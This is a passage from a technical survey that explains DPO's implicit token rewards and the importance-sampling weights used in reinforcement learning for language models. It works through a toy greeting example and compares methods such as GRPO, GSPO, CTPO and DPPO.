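Here $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. At the optimum for $\beta = 1$, "Dear Anna" has probability 0.475 instead of 0.25, so its log-ratio is 0.643. Each of the other greetings has probability 0.175 and a log-ratio of −0.357. The two log-ratios differ by exactly 1, as do the rewards.

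The gradient of this loss is $-\sigma(-u)\,\nabla u$, where $\sigma(-u)$ is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong preference. Since $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ is a sum over tokens, every token of the preferred response gets the same upward push and every token of the rejected response the same downward push, so DPO broadcasts in the sense of the previous section. When the two responses share a beginning, the pushes on the shared tokens cancel. In the pair "Dear Anna" and "Dear Bob", only the names get a net push. In the pair "Dear Anna" and "Hey Bob", all four words do.

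### The same loss from token rewards

For the token-level derivation, *From $r$ to $Q^*$* supposes that every token earns a reward $r(s,a)$ and that the reader's reward for a response is the sum. The Bradley-Terry model then compares two sums. The soft Bellman equations describe the best policy, with the token's reward added:

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + V^*(s,a), \qquad \pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{(Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s))/\beta}$$

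A finished response now has a value of 0, because $r$ already includes the reward for its last token. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

When we add this up along a response, the values of the intermediate prefixes cancel as before, and only the value of the prompt is left:

$$\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) = \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} + V^*(x)$$

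By the chain rule, the sum on the right is the log-ratio of the whole response, and $V^*(x)$ equals $\beta \log Z(x)$. The equation is therefore the sequence-level one and leads to the same loss. *DPO Meets PPO* independently derived the same result by almost the same steps.

What the token-level derivation adds is a score for each token, the *implicit token reward* $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. At the optimum for the greetings with $\beta = 1$, the scores are:

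| Greeting | First word | Second word | Total | Reader's reward minus 0.36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dear Anna | +0.26 | +0.38 | +0.64 | +0.64 |
| Dear Bob | +0.26 | −0.62 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| Hey Anna | −0.36 | 0 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| Hey Bob | −0.36 | 0 | −0.36 | −0.36 |

These numbers are advantages for the improved policy with its KL penalty. They resemble the advantages under the reference model, which were +0.25 for "Dear", +0.5 for "Anna" and −0.5 for "Bob". "Bob" loses more than "Anna" gains because the improved model would usually write "Anna" at that point, so a letter that begins with "Dear" is already worth 0.62.

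Both derivations require the two responses to answer the same prompt. Suppose the reference model already writes the right greeting 90% of the time for a second, easier prompt. A right greeting earns 1 for either prompt, so a reader would be indifferent between the two. But $\log Z$ is 0.93 for the easy prompt, so the log-ratio of its right greeting is only 0.07 at the optimum, compared with 0.64 for the letter to Anna. Without the normalizers, the formula would predict that the reader picks the letter to Anna 64% of the time. So a developer can't build DPO pairs by matching a praised answer from one conversation with a criticized answer from another.

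The token-level derivation also requires a deterministic environment. In a random one, it leaves out a term that *DPO Meets PPO* writes out, the gap between the expected value of the next state and the value of the state that followed. This gap is zero for plain text. But when a model queries a search tool, a reader may prefer one transcript because the tool happened to return a better page, and DPO would credit the query. *From $r$ to $Q^*$* suggests that DPO on complete transcripts could teach web-browsing agents how to explore, but its derivation doesn't cover pages that change between visits.

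### Evidence that the scores find the mistakes

The existence of token scores is little evidence of their quality. *From $r$ to $Q^*$* proves that any language model, even one with random weights, is optimal for some token reward. Experiments are needed to determine whether DPO gives low scores to the words that readers objected to.

The paper's evidence on this point is three examples. They use Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, trained on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, the writer had named a salary range of $38,000 to $45,000 in an interview and received an offer of $38,000 for an entry-level job. The paper takes a correct summary, changes the offer to 250k and the job to a management position, and colors each token by its implicit reward. The two false details stood out, while the other words, including those between the two errors, scored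 about the same in both versions. In the other examples, the details that stood out were an invented "busted knee" and an "iPhone" that didn't belong in a question about cameras.

The researchers call this result qualitative and ask for larger studies. They used three examples, too few to estimate a success rate, and the errors they inserted were glaring. A stronger test would alter several hundred summaries and count how often the altered word gets the lowest score. It would also include subtle errors, such as a wrong reason for a decision.

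Their other experiment used *beam search*, which extends several partial texts at once with likely next tokens and keeps only the most probable results. At the optimum, $\beta$ times the log-probability of a response equals its reward plus $\beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$, minus a constant. Searching for the most probable text therefore also favors high reward, with a bonus for text that is likely under the reference model. On 256 test prompts, GPT-4 compared the model's summaries with human-preferred ones. Using five beams instead of one raised the model's win rate by 10 to 15 percentage points. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the search was exploiting flaws in the learned reward.

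This result fits the theory but doesn't rule out other explanations, since translation systems have long used beam search without any training on preferences. The reported gains are for three DPO models with different values of $\beta$, so they don't show how much the same search would have helped the model before DPO. The search also doesn't test whether the score of a single token is right, because it ranks partial texts by their total scores.

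*From $r$ to $Q^*$* also explains why preferred responses often become less likely during DPO training. If we average the implicit reward over responses that the reference model writes, we get

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big] = -\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

which is negative as soon as the two models differ. For the greetings it is 0.25 × 0.643 − 0.75 × 0.357 = −0.107. Developers commonly make the reference model by training it on the preferred responses first. Those responses are then typical of the reference model, and their average score has to fall. In the researchers' runs, the scores of preferred and rejected responses both fell after such a start while the gap between them grew. Without that first stage, the preferred responses kept scores above zero. The paper counts this among the phenomena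 that the original bandit derivation leaves unexplained. But the identity above holds for whole responses just as it does for tokens, so the token view isn't needed here.

### What a set of pairs leaves open

Suppose the file contains a single pair, with "Dear Anna" preferred to "Hey Bob", and $\beta = 1$. One model could raise the probability of "Dear" from 0.5 to 0.731 and leave the names at 0.5. Its implicit rewards are +0.38 for "Dear", −0.62 for "Hey" and 0 for both names. Another model could leave the greetings at 0.5 and write "Anna" with probability 0.731 after either one, which gives +0.38 to "Anna", −0.62 to "Bob" and 0 to the greetings. In both cases, the preferred response's total reward is higher by 1, so the loss is the same, 0.313, even though the difference comes from the greeting in the first model and the name in the second.

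A pair can also leave a token's probability unconstrained. When "Dear Anna" is preferred to "Dear Bob", the probability of "Dear" cancels out of the loss because both responses begin with it. The partly trained model from earlier writes "Dear" 80% of the time and follows it with "Anna" 90% of the time. A model that writes "Dear" 10% of the time and "Hey" the rest, but still follows "Dear" with "Anna" 90% of the time, has exactly the same loss on this pair.

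Enough comparisons among all four greetings would remove this freedom by fixing the differences between their log-probabilities. Since the probabilities add up to 1, those differences determine the probability of every word. Real prompts have far too many possible responses for this, so the split among tokens has to come from generalization. Suppose that in thousands of pairs the preferred letter names the right recipient, while the other words differ for no particular reason. Training on each pair updates the probabilities of all its words, but the updates to the other words mostly cancel across the dataset. The updates that favor copying the name from the prompt add up, because the network uses the same parameters to copy it each time. DPO then assigns credit by averaging over many examples, as broadcasting does in reinforcement learning, except that the examples come from a fixed dataset.

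No number of preference pairs can reveal how a reader's reward is divided among the tokens. One reader might feel nothing until the greeting is complete and then award 1 for "Dear Anna". Another might award 0.5 on seeing "Dear", then add 0.5 for "Anna" or subtract 0.5 for "Bob". The two readers give the same total to every greeting, so they express the same preferences, and DPO gives "Dear" a score of +0.26 for both. *From $r$ to $Q^*$* proves more generally that implicit rewards can represent any token reward up to potential-based shaping. Shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, so this does no harm to the trained model, but it means that the implicit rewards do not record how a person reacted to each word.

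### Methods that build on token scores

Three methods from 2024 explicitly use tokens. Most of the comparisons use two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often an AI judge prefers a model's answers to 805 instructions over those of a strong reference system. The AlpacaEval 2 win rates below are length-controlled to correct for the judge's bias toward long answers. Arena-Hard makes a similar comparison on 500 demanding technical questions.

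Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, changed the loss itself. They had noticed that, during DPO training, the model's divergence from the reference model grows faster on rejected responses than on preferred ones. Their method, TDPO, starts from a KL-penalized choice at each prefix, with token values taken from the reference model. For the greetings, this is the policy from ordinary values that gave "Dear Anna" a probability of 0.455 instead of 0.475. The normalizers now belong to the prefixes, and two different responses pass through different prefixes, so the normalizers no longer cancel. Zeng and colleagues show that one can replace them with a KL term:

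$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(u - \delta), \qquad \delta = \beta\, D(y_l) - \beta\, D(y_w)$$

$D(y)$ sums the next-token divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$ over the prefixes of $y$. Under the policy from ordinary values, $u$ is 0.88 for "Dear Anna" against "Hey Bob". $D$ is 0.151 for "Dear Anna" and 0.031 for "Hey Bob", so $\delta$ is −0.12 and $u - \delta$ is 1, which is again the difference between the rewards.

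In a test on dialogues with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, this version barely improved on DPO in accuracy, measured against the preferred responses in the test data (60.1% versus 59.4%). Its answers were more varied, with an entropy of 4.73 versus 3.20. A second version raised accuracy much more, to 67.3%, with an entropy of 4.92. That version halves $\delta$ and ignores the gradient of the preferred response's divergence, because Zeng and colleagues found that the first version pushed this divergence up. These are sensible engineering changes, but they don't follow from the token-level derivation, so the result only weakly supports it.

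Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, used the implicit rewards to choose which tokens to train on. Their method, SePO, first trains a small "oracle" model with DPO. It then scores every token in the preference data by the log of the ratio between the probabilities that the oracle and its reference model assign to that token. SePO keeps the highest-scoring 30% of tokens in each preferred response and the lowest-scoring 30% in each rejected one, and trains a larger model on only these tokens.

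Yang and colleagues tested SePO on five models with 1.1 to 13 billion parameters, and it had the best Arena-Hard result on all of them. On AlpacaEval 2, LLaMA2-Chat-7B reached 14.4% with SePO and 7.8% with DPO. Much of that lead probably comes from averaging log-probabilities per token and using no reference model, because SimPO, another direct preference method that does both but trains on all tokens, reached 13.6%. In mathematics and coding, SePO beat the other methods in only 40% of the comparisons, perhaps because leaving out tokens breaks up a chain of reasoning.

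A more informative experiment changed only the size of the oracle that chose tokens for the same 6.9-billion-parameter model. An oracle with 410 million parameters led to a win rate of 13%, about the same as DPO on all tokens. The largest, with 1.4 billion, did 1.8 points better. The smallest, with 70 million, led to a win rate of about 5.7%, hardly above the 5.0% the model started with. The token scores must therefore contain information about which tokens to train on, at least when the oracle is good enough.

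Yang and colleagues also trained the oracle on random subsets of the 61,135 pairs. For LLaMA2-Chat-7B, an oracle trained on fewer than about 30,000 pairs, half of the total, chose tokens that left the model worse than before training. For the 13-billion-parameter model the threshold was 70%, about 43,000 pairs. For the smallest model it was 40%, but this threshold is uncertain because that model started from a win rate of 1.26%, about ten wins in 805. These results agree with the argument from single pairs. DPO needs a lot of data before its split among tokens is worth using.

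### Token rewards in reinforcement learning

*DPO Meets PPO* introduces Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), which trains a model with DPO and then runs PPO. The PPO reward is the DPO model's implicit reward at every token, plus a small reward model's score at the end of the response.

The paper also argues that the token-level formulation is better in theory. It considers a learner that is rewarded with a strong model's log-probabilities and must find the response with the highest probability under that model. If the vocabulary has $A$ tokens and the response has $H$, a learner that receives only the total reward needs $A^H$ tries. A learner that receives the reward for every token needs at most $A^{\xi+1}$, provided that some response has a probability of at least $A^{-\xi}$ and $\xi + 1$ is no larger than $H$. With two tokens, a length of 20 and $\xi = 5$, that is 64 tries instead of about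 a million. The learner needs fewer tries because it can discard any opening whose probability is below 1 in 32, since adding tokens cannot raise it.

The proof is correct, but it compares two kinds of feedback, not two formulations. A learner that treats each token as an action and receives one score at the end would also need a million tries, in line with the lower bound by Shin and colleagues. People who compare complete answers don't supply token rewards, so RTO has to estimate them with a DPO model trained on labels for complete answers.

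The experiments provide better support. All results below are for Llama-3-8B trained on the preference dataset UltraFeedback. The Arena-Hard scores are corrected for style.

| Method | Where the training signal applies | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairs of whole responses | 17.4 | 13.2 |
| TDPO | pairs, with a KL term for each prefix | 20.1 | 13.2 |
| SimPO | pairs, by average log-probability per token | 25.5 | 14.5 |
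| PPO | reward model's score at the last token | 19.5 | 16.2 |
| RTO, rewards delayed | everything at the last token | 21.1 | 13.1 |
| RTO, by sentence | at the end of each sentence | 23.8 | 19.0 |
| RTO | at every token | 27.0 | 20.3 |
| RTO, shaping only | at every token, total equal to the reward model's score | 27.5 | 19.2 |

The first three versions of RTO in the table give a response the same total reward and differ only in when the learner receives it. Giving reward at every token instead of at the end added 5.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.2 on Arena-Hard. The last version subtracts the sum of the implicit rewards at the last token, so they cancel out of the total and only shape the learning, and its results are about as good. DPO's implicit reward therefore helped PPO mainly by providing earlier feedback on each response. RTO also matched PPO's result with about an eighth of the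 data. SimPO came close to RTO on AlpacaEval 2 without any token rewards, but not on Arena-Hard. TDPO beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and matched it on Arena-Hard.

### Labels for whole responses and the quality of beginnings

A model generates a response from beginning to end and cannot revise what it has already written, but a preference label applies only to the complete text. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, argue that this mismatch limits DPO and similar methods. In their example, about solar panels, the preferred answer begins by explaining that the cells absorb sunlight, and the rejected one begins by claiming that they discharge mystical energy from moonbeams. Training can make the total scores of the two answers very different while their first few words still score about the same. The first words are the most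 uncertain, and mistakes in them affect everything that follows, but the total gives each early token the same weight as each of the hundreds of later ones.

This couldn't happen at the exact optimum. "Hey" gets a score of −0.36 as soon as the model writes it, because the value of the prefix includes everything that can still follow. Xiao and colleagues prove that comparing prefixes of equal length leads to the same optimal policy as comparing complete responses, as long as the comparison adds the value of each prefix. The gap they describe therefore comes from training on limited data, not from a flaw in the DPO objective.

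Nobody knows the values of the beginnings of responses, so Xiao and colleagues use the original preference label instead. Their method, POET, cuts the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter and trains as usual. To check that the label still applies, they had a model complete the shortened responses and a reward model judge the completed responses. The ranking stayed the same in 91% to 99% of pairs, depending on the dataset.

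On the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, POET raised DPO's AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 11.8 points. Xiao and colleagues compared it with two other ways of changing which tokens count:

| Tokens that count in the loss | With DPO | With SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| all tokens of both responses | 12.9 | 20.0 |
| a random subset (SamPO) | 22.4 | 19.6 |
| all, with sharply decreasing weights (D²PO) | 15.1 | 12.5 |
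| both responses cut to the shorter length (POET) | 24.7 | 24.2 |

The second row is a problem for their explanation, because a random subset of tokens doesn't favor the beginning, yet it gave DPO most of the same gain. DPO adds up token scores, so if preferred answers tend to be longer, a model can fit the labels partly by favoring long answers. SamPO, which uses the random subset, is designed to remove this effect, and POET also removes the length difference. SimPO already averages over length. The random subset didn't help SimPO, but POET still added 4.2 points, a smaller gain that is better evidence that beginnings matter.

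The clearest support comes from safety training, where a refusal and a harmful answer usually differ from the first words onward. POET raised the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 45.2% to 82.1% for Mistral and from 78.3% to 87.3% for Llama-3-8B. Results on other tests varied. With Llama-3-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate rose from 65.9% to 70.4%, but the Arena-Hard score, which is not corrected for length, fell from 36.3% to 29.1% as the answers became shorter.

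In one setting POET made SimPO worse by 2.8 points. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to pairs whose ranking changed when the responses were shortened, since only 93.8% of pairs kept their order there. But the share of preserved rankings can't be the whole explanation, because the Mistral experiments had the lowest share, 91.4%, and some of the largest gains. Xiao and colleagues also warn against using POET where the end of a response decides its quality. If two solutions to a mathematics problem differ mainly in the final answer, shortening the longer one may remove the answer that the preference depended on.

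## How should training correct for samples from an older model?

The gradient formulas for reinforcement learning average over responses sampled from the current model, but the training samples often come from a slightly different one. Training can correct for this by weighting each sample, and the token-level and sequence-level formulations lead to different weights.

### Why samples go stale

A model generates a response one token at a time, so extra hardware can't speed up a single long response much, but it lets developers generate more responses at once. They therefore generate a large batch, split it into smaller ones and update the model on each in turn. After the first update, the remaining responses come from an older version of the model. Some systems also generate and train at the same time, so several versions of the model may contribute to one response, according to *Stabilizing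 Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* by Alibaba's Qwen team.

Even before the first update, the samples can come from a slightly different distribution than that of the model being trained. Developers usually generate text with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. The two programs round numbers differently, so the same parameters give slightly different token probabilities. The difference is larger in *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, called "experts". A tiny rounding error can change which experts handle a token, and token probabilities may then change sharply.

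### Weighting by the likelihood ratio

The standard correction, *importance sampling*, multiplies each sample by its likelihood ratio, the probability of the output under the current model divided by that under the model that sampled it. With $\mu$ for the sampling model and $f$ for any quantity to average,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[f(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\Big[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\, f(y)\Big]$$

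Suppose the reference model wrote the greetings, each with probability 0.25, and the partly trained model now gives "Dear Anna" a probability of 0.72. The ratio for "Dear Anna" is 0.72/0.25 = 2.88. A quarter of the old samples are "Dear Anna", so the weighted average reward is 0.25 × 2.88 = 0.72, which is the partly trained model's expected reward.

By the chain rule, this ratio is the product of the token ratios, 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for "Dear" and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for "Anna", so it equals 2.88. The exact gradient weights both words by 2.88, while GRPO, like PPO, weights each word by its own ratio.

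Suppose a parameter controls the choice between "Dear" and "Hey". When "Dear" has probability 0.8, the derivative of the log-probability is 0.2 for "Dear" and −0.8 for "Hey". The exact ratio gives a gradient of 0.25 × 2.88 × 0.2 = 0.144, while the token ratio gives 0.25 × 1.6 × 0.2 = 0.08. The token ratio omits the name's factor of 1.8, so the update for "Dear" is computed as if the old model still chose the name, picking "Anna" only half the time. The update for the name omits the factor of 1.6 for "Dear", so it underestimates how often the current model begins with "Dear". In general, the factors for earlier tokens correct how often the model reaches a prefix, and those for later tokens correct what happens after it.

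The exact ratio is hard to use because it is a product of one factor per token. If every token of a 1,000-token response is 1% more likely under the current model, the ratio is $1.01^{1000}$, about 21,000, and this one response outweighs the rest of the batch. The problem remains when the tokens' ratios lie on both sides of 1, as real ones do. If each token's ratio is 1.1 or 0.9 with equal chance, more than half of 1,000-token responses have a ratio below 0.01, and a few very large ratios make up most of the average. By the usual estimate, a batch of 21,000 such responses is about as informative as one sample from the current model. Han and Hu warn that the ratios for long records of agents' work can span several orders of magnitude.

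GRPO and PPO also clip the ratio. A token in an above-average response stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio passes an upper limit such as 1.2, because the update has already raised its probability enough. A token in a below-average response stops contributing once its ratio falls below a limit such as 0.8. Clipping does not limit the ratio in the opposite direction in either case. If rounding errors make a token's probability 0.001 in the sampling program and 0.9 in the training program, its weight in a below-average response can reach 900.

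### One ratio for the whole response

GRPO training of very large models sometimes collapsed, and the Qwen researchers couldn't rescue such runs by returning to an earlier checkpoint, adjusting the clipping limits or changing the problems. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, blamed the token ratios. They proposed that "the unit of optimization objective should match the unit of reward". Since the reward belongs to the complete response, their method, GSPO, gives the response a single ratio:

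$$s(y) = \Big(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\Big)^{1/T}$$

This weight is the geometric mean of the response's $T$ token ratios. A 1,000-token response whose token ratios are all 1.01 gets a weight of 1.01 instead of 21,000, and "Dear Anna" gets $\sqrt{2.88}$ = 1.70. Every token in a response gets the same weight and the same GRPO group score, so clipping drops either the whole response or none of it.

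The main experiment used Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, and made four updates per batch. GSPO trained stably and did better than GRPO on competition mathematics and programming with the same amount of compute. Its clipping limits were 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for GRPO. GSPO clipped about a hundred times as large a share of tokens as GRPO but still learned faster, which Zheng and colleagues take as a sign that GRPO's token gradients are mostly noise.

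The model's experts were a particular problem for GRPO. After each update, about 10% of the experts that handled a given response changed, and the token ratios fluctuated wildly. GRPO converged only with *Routing Replay*, which records the experts used for each token and reuses them during the update, while GSPO converged without it.

The result is useful, but the explanation has two weak points. Zheng and colleagues argue that a token ratio can't correct anything because importance sampling needs many samples and each position has only one. But having one sample per position does not bias the ratio. If the old model picks "Dear" and "Hey" equally often, weighting them by 1.6 and 0.4 reproduces the current model's probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 on average. The objection would also apply to GSPO, which has only one sample of each long response. GRPO is biased because it omits the factors for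 the earlier and later tokens.

GSPO's ratio is not the exact correction either. Under the reference model, the exact ratios of the four greetings must average 1, but GSPO's ratios, which here are the square roots of the exact ones, average 0.88. Weighting the old samples by GSPO's ratios gives an average reward of 0.42 instead of 0.72.

GSPO's stability probably comes from taking the nth root of the response ratio, where n is the response's length in tokens, rather than from treating the whole response as one action. If the logarithm of each token ratio fluctuates independently by 0.1, the logarithm of GSPO's ratio for 1,000 tokens fluctuates by only 0.003, while that of the exact response ratio fluctuates by 3.2. The root also keeps most weights so close to 1 that GSPO hardly reweights the responses, and which responses it drops matters more. The clipping limit is looser for longer responses.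 A GSPO ratio of 1.0004 corresponds to an exact ratio of 1.5 for 1,000 tokens and about 55 for 10,000.

### The token objective as an approximation

Five months later, in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, the same team gave token ratios a justification. If the ratio of token $t$ is $1+\delta_t$ and each $\delta_t$ is small, then

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T}(1+\delta_t) \approx 1 + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t$$

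The gradient of the sum on the right is the sum of the gradients of the token ratios. GRPO computes this gradient, apart from its clipping and scaling. Weighting each token by its own ratio therefore approximates the exact correction, as long as the products of the $\delta_t$ are negligible.

| Response | Exact ratio | First-order estimate | GSPO's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens, each with ratio 1.001 | 1.105 | 1.1 | 1.001 |
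| "Dear Anna", with ratios 1.6 and 1.8 | 2.88 | 2.4 | 1.70 |
| 1,000 tokens, each with ratio 1.01 | about 21,000 | 11 | 1.01 |

In the last row every $\delta_t$ is only 0.01, but the estimate is far off because there are so many of them. The two models therefore have to be closer for long responses than for short ones. The team says they can be kept close by reducing the numerical differences between the two programs and by limiting how old the samples get.

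They tested this on another version of the 30-billion-parameter model, using 4,096 mathematics problems and responses of up to 32,768 tokens. To make the test hard, they generated text at a lower numerical precision than they used for training. They made one update per batch of 1,024 responses, so the samples weren't stale and the token ratios corrected only for differences between the generation and training programs. This plain method worked best, and training quickly collapsed when they removed the ratios. When they divided each response's gradient by its length, as GRPO and GSPO both do, training remained stable but the results were worse.

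They then made two, four or eight updates per batch. With more than one update, training needed both clipping and Routing Replay, and leaving out either made it collapse early in the runs with two and four updates. Replaying the experts chosen by the training program worked better with two updates, while replaying those chosen by the text-generating program worked better with four or eight. The drawback of replay is that the update applies to a model with fixed experts rather than to the model that will generate the next batch.

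The team clipped the ratio for each token in these experiments and left clipping whole responses for future work. They therefore didn't compare this method with GSPO, and the results don't show whether it helps to clip by whole response, the unit that receives the reward. They do show that token ratios can train a large mixture-of-experts model stably, which the 2025 argument for GSPO had made look unlikely.

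### What the token ratios leave out

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive the exact size of the error. Write $J$ for the expected reward of a model and $\rho_t$ for the ratio of token $t$. Then

$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\Big[R\sum_{t}(\rho_t - 1)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\Big[R\sum_{t}(\rho_t - 1)\Big(1 - \prod_{j>t}\rho_j\Big)\Big]$$

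The first term is the improvement that the token objective measures, and the second is the error in that measurement. For the greetings, the first term is 0.25 × (0.6 + 0.8) = 0.35. In the second term, "Dear" contributes 0.25 × 0.6 × (1 − 1.8) = −0.12, and "Anna" contributes nothing because no token follows it. Subtracting the second term from the first gives 0.47, the true improvement from 0.25 to 0.72. The error consists of products of changes at different tokens, and a change at an early token can combine with changes at more later tokens.

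In *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) restore the missing factors for earlier tokens only. Their method, CTPO, weights each token by a *cumulative ratio*, the product of all token ratios up to and including its own. They prove that this gives exactly the right gradient on average, with less variance than the full ratio. The later factors average 1 given the prefix, so including them would only add noise. If the two models differ slightly and by the same amount at every position, the full ratio has about ten times the variance of the cumulative ratio at token 100 of a 1,000-token response.

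The proof assumes that each token comes with its own advantage, one that already reflects how the current model would continue. CTPO doesn't estimate such advantages. Like GRPO, it gives every token the score of the whole response, which depends on later tokens that the old model chose. The later factors then matter again:

| Weight on the old samples | Gradient for "Dear" over "Hey" | Gradient for "Anna" over "Bob" after "Dear" |
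|---|---|---|
| exact ratio | 0.144 | 0.072 |
| token ratio (GRPO) | 0.080 | 0.045 |
| cumulative ratio with response scores (CTPO) | 0.080 | 0.072 |
| geometric mean (GSPO) | 0.119 | 0.064 |

These are averages over the four greetings, with the mean reward of 0.25 as the baseline and without clipping or division by length. The cumulative ratio corrects the last word completely and the first word no better than GRPO does. GSPO comes fairly close here because the response has only two words. In a 1,000-token response, GSPO's root would remove nearly all of the correction.

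Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models to solve competition problems while running Python code, with responses of up to 8,000 tokens. Averaged over four benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 43.2% of problems with GRPO, 47.7% with GSPO and 51.4% with CTPO. The 14-billion-parameter model solved 54.6%, 55.5% and 58.8%, respectively, though GRPO did best on one of the four benchmarks.

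Most of that last gain seems to come from the clipping, since CTPO with fixed limits reached only 55.7% on the larger model, hardly better than GSPO. The logarithm of a cumulative ratio varies more as more factors are multiplied in, so a fixed limit clipped up to 20% of late tokens and almost no early ones. CTPO scales the logarithm of the limit with the square root of the token's position, which raises the limit from 1.05 at the first token to about 4.9 at the thousandth.

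### Limiting the change in long responses

A learner can also avoid a large correction by keeping the current model close to the one that generated the samples. The *trust region* is the region where the approximation is reliable. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how small this region must be for long texts.

In the classical analysis, the distribution of each token can differ slightly between the older and current models, and by token $t$ the distribution of prefixes may differ by up to $t-1$ times that amount. Summing these differences over a response of $T$ tokens gives an error of at most $T(T-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the largest KL divergence between the two models at any prefix. With $T$ = 4,096 and $\delta$ = 0.0001, the bound is 1,677, which is too large to be useful for a reward between 0 and 1.

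Li and colleagues prove tighter limits on the error, which grow more slowly with length. For the same example, if the models differ little over the response as a whole, the error is at most 4.1. This still exceeds the entire range of the reward, although Li and colleagues call their guarantees meaningful for long responses. The learner would need an estimated gain above 4.1 to be sure of any improvement, but the true gain can never exceed 1. A useful guarantee would require a much smaller divergence.

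They also point out that clipping single tokens only changes the gradient and leaves the two models as far apart as before. Their method therefore drops a whole response if the divergence at any of its tokens exceeds a threshold. In a test on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, PPO's clipping increased the mismatch between the models, while dropping responses kept training stable. The threshold was 0.05, which is 500 times the divergence in their numerical example, so the theory can't explain this success.

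Li and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't apply to the remaining responses unless the two models are close at every prefix, in which case the rule drops nothing. They recommend watching the share of accepted responses as a warning sign and keeping it above 70%. The rule also drops long responses more often, because they have more chances to break it. If one token in 10,000 exceeds the threshold, the rule drops about 10% of 1,000-token responses and 63% of 10,000-token ones.

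Qi and colleagues still apply the limit to each token, but their method, DPPO, limits the change in the probability distribution instead of the probability ratio. A rare token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 has a ratio of 100, so PPO clips it, although its probability has risen by only about one percentage point. A common token whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80 has a ratio of 0.81, so PPO with a lower limit of 0.8 doesn't clip it, although its probability has fallen by 19 points. In its simplest form, DPPO uses only the absolute change in the sampled token's probability.

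Qi and colleagues tested several methods on 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve before training, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. DPPO came close. Methods with no trust region collapsed, and so did the Qwen team's token-level method from December 2025. Qi and colleagues trace the Qwen method's collapse to its measuring change from probabilities that the training program recomputed, instead of those that the text-generating program used. When they made DPPO use the recomputed probabilities, it collapsed too.

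At most 0.5% of updates cut the probability of a token in a below-average response by more than 0.5, and blocking only these updates was enough to stabilize training.

All of these limits are the same at every token position, although in the exact error formula an early change has more later tokens to combine with. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) modifies DPPO's rule to account for this. Its method, CPPO, allows late tokens to change up to 25% more than early ones. It also tightens the limit for the next token when the running average of the change over the prefix gets too high.

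The other methods in the comparison include MinPRO, which uses the prefix ratio, and two versions of Li and colleagues' rule. The table shows the average percentage of AIME problems from 2024 to 2026 that were solved.

| Method | What the limit applies to | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | each token's ratio | 27.9 | 24.0 | 38.2 |
| MinPRO | the prefix's ratio | 27.7 | 29.7 | 48.1 |
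| DPPO | change in each token's distribution | 28.2 | 28.9 | 49.2 |
| Li and colleagues, maximum | whole response, by its worst token | 25.2 | 26.7 | 20.3 |
| Li and colleagues, average | whole response, by its average token | 26.9 | 28.0 | 49.0 |
| CPPO | each token, given the change before it | 31.9 | 31.1 | 54.8 |

CPPO differs from DPPO only in how it spreads the allowed change over the response. When Mao and colleagues shuffled the position limits within each response, the 1.7-billion-parameter model did worse, so the order of the limits matters, not just their variety. Each score is the best that a run reached on the same problems, which somewhat inflates the results for every method. The theory again guarantees nothing, because with CPPO's settings for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the error bound for an 8,000-token response is about 360,000, while the reward is at most 1. This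 bound is eight times lower than with a uniform limit, which supports the way CPPO spreads the limits but doesn't show that an update is safe.

### Which objective each ratio serves

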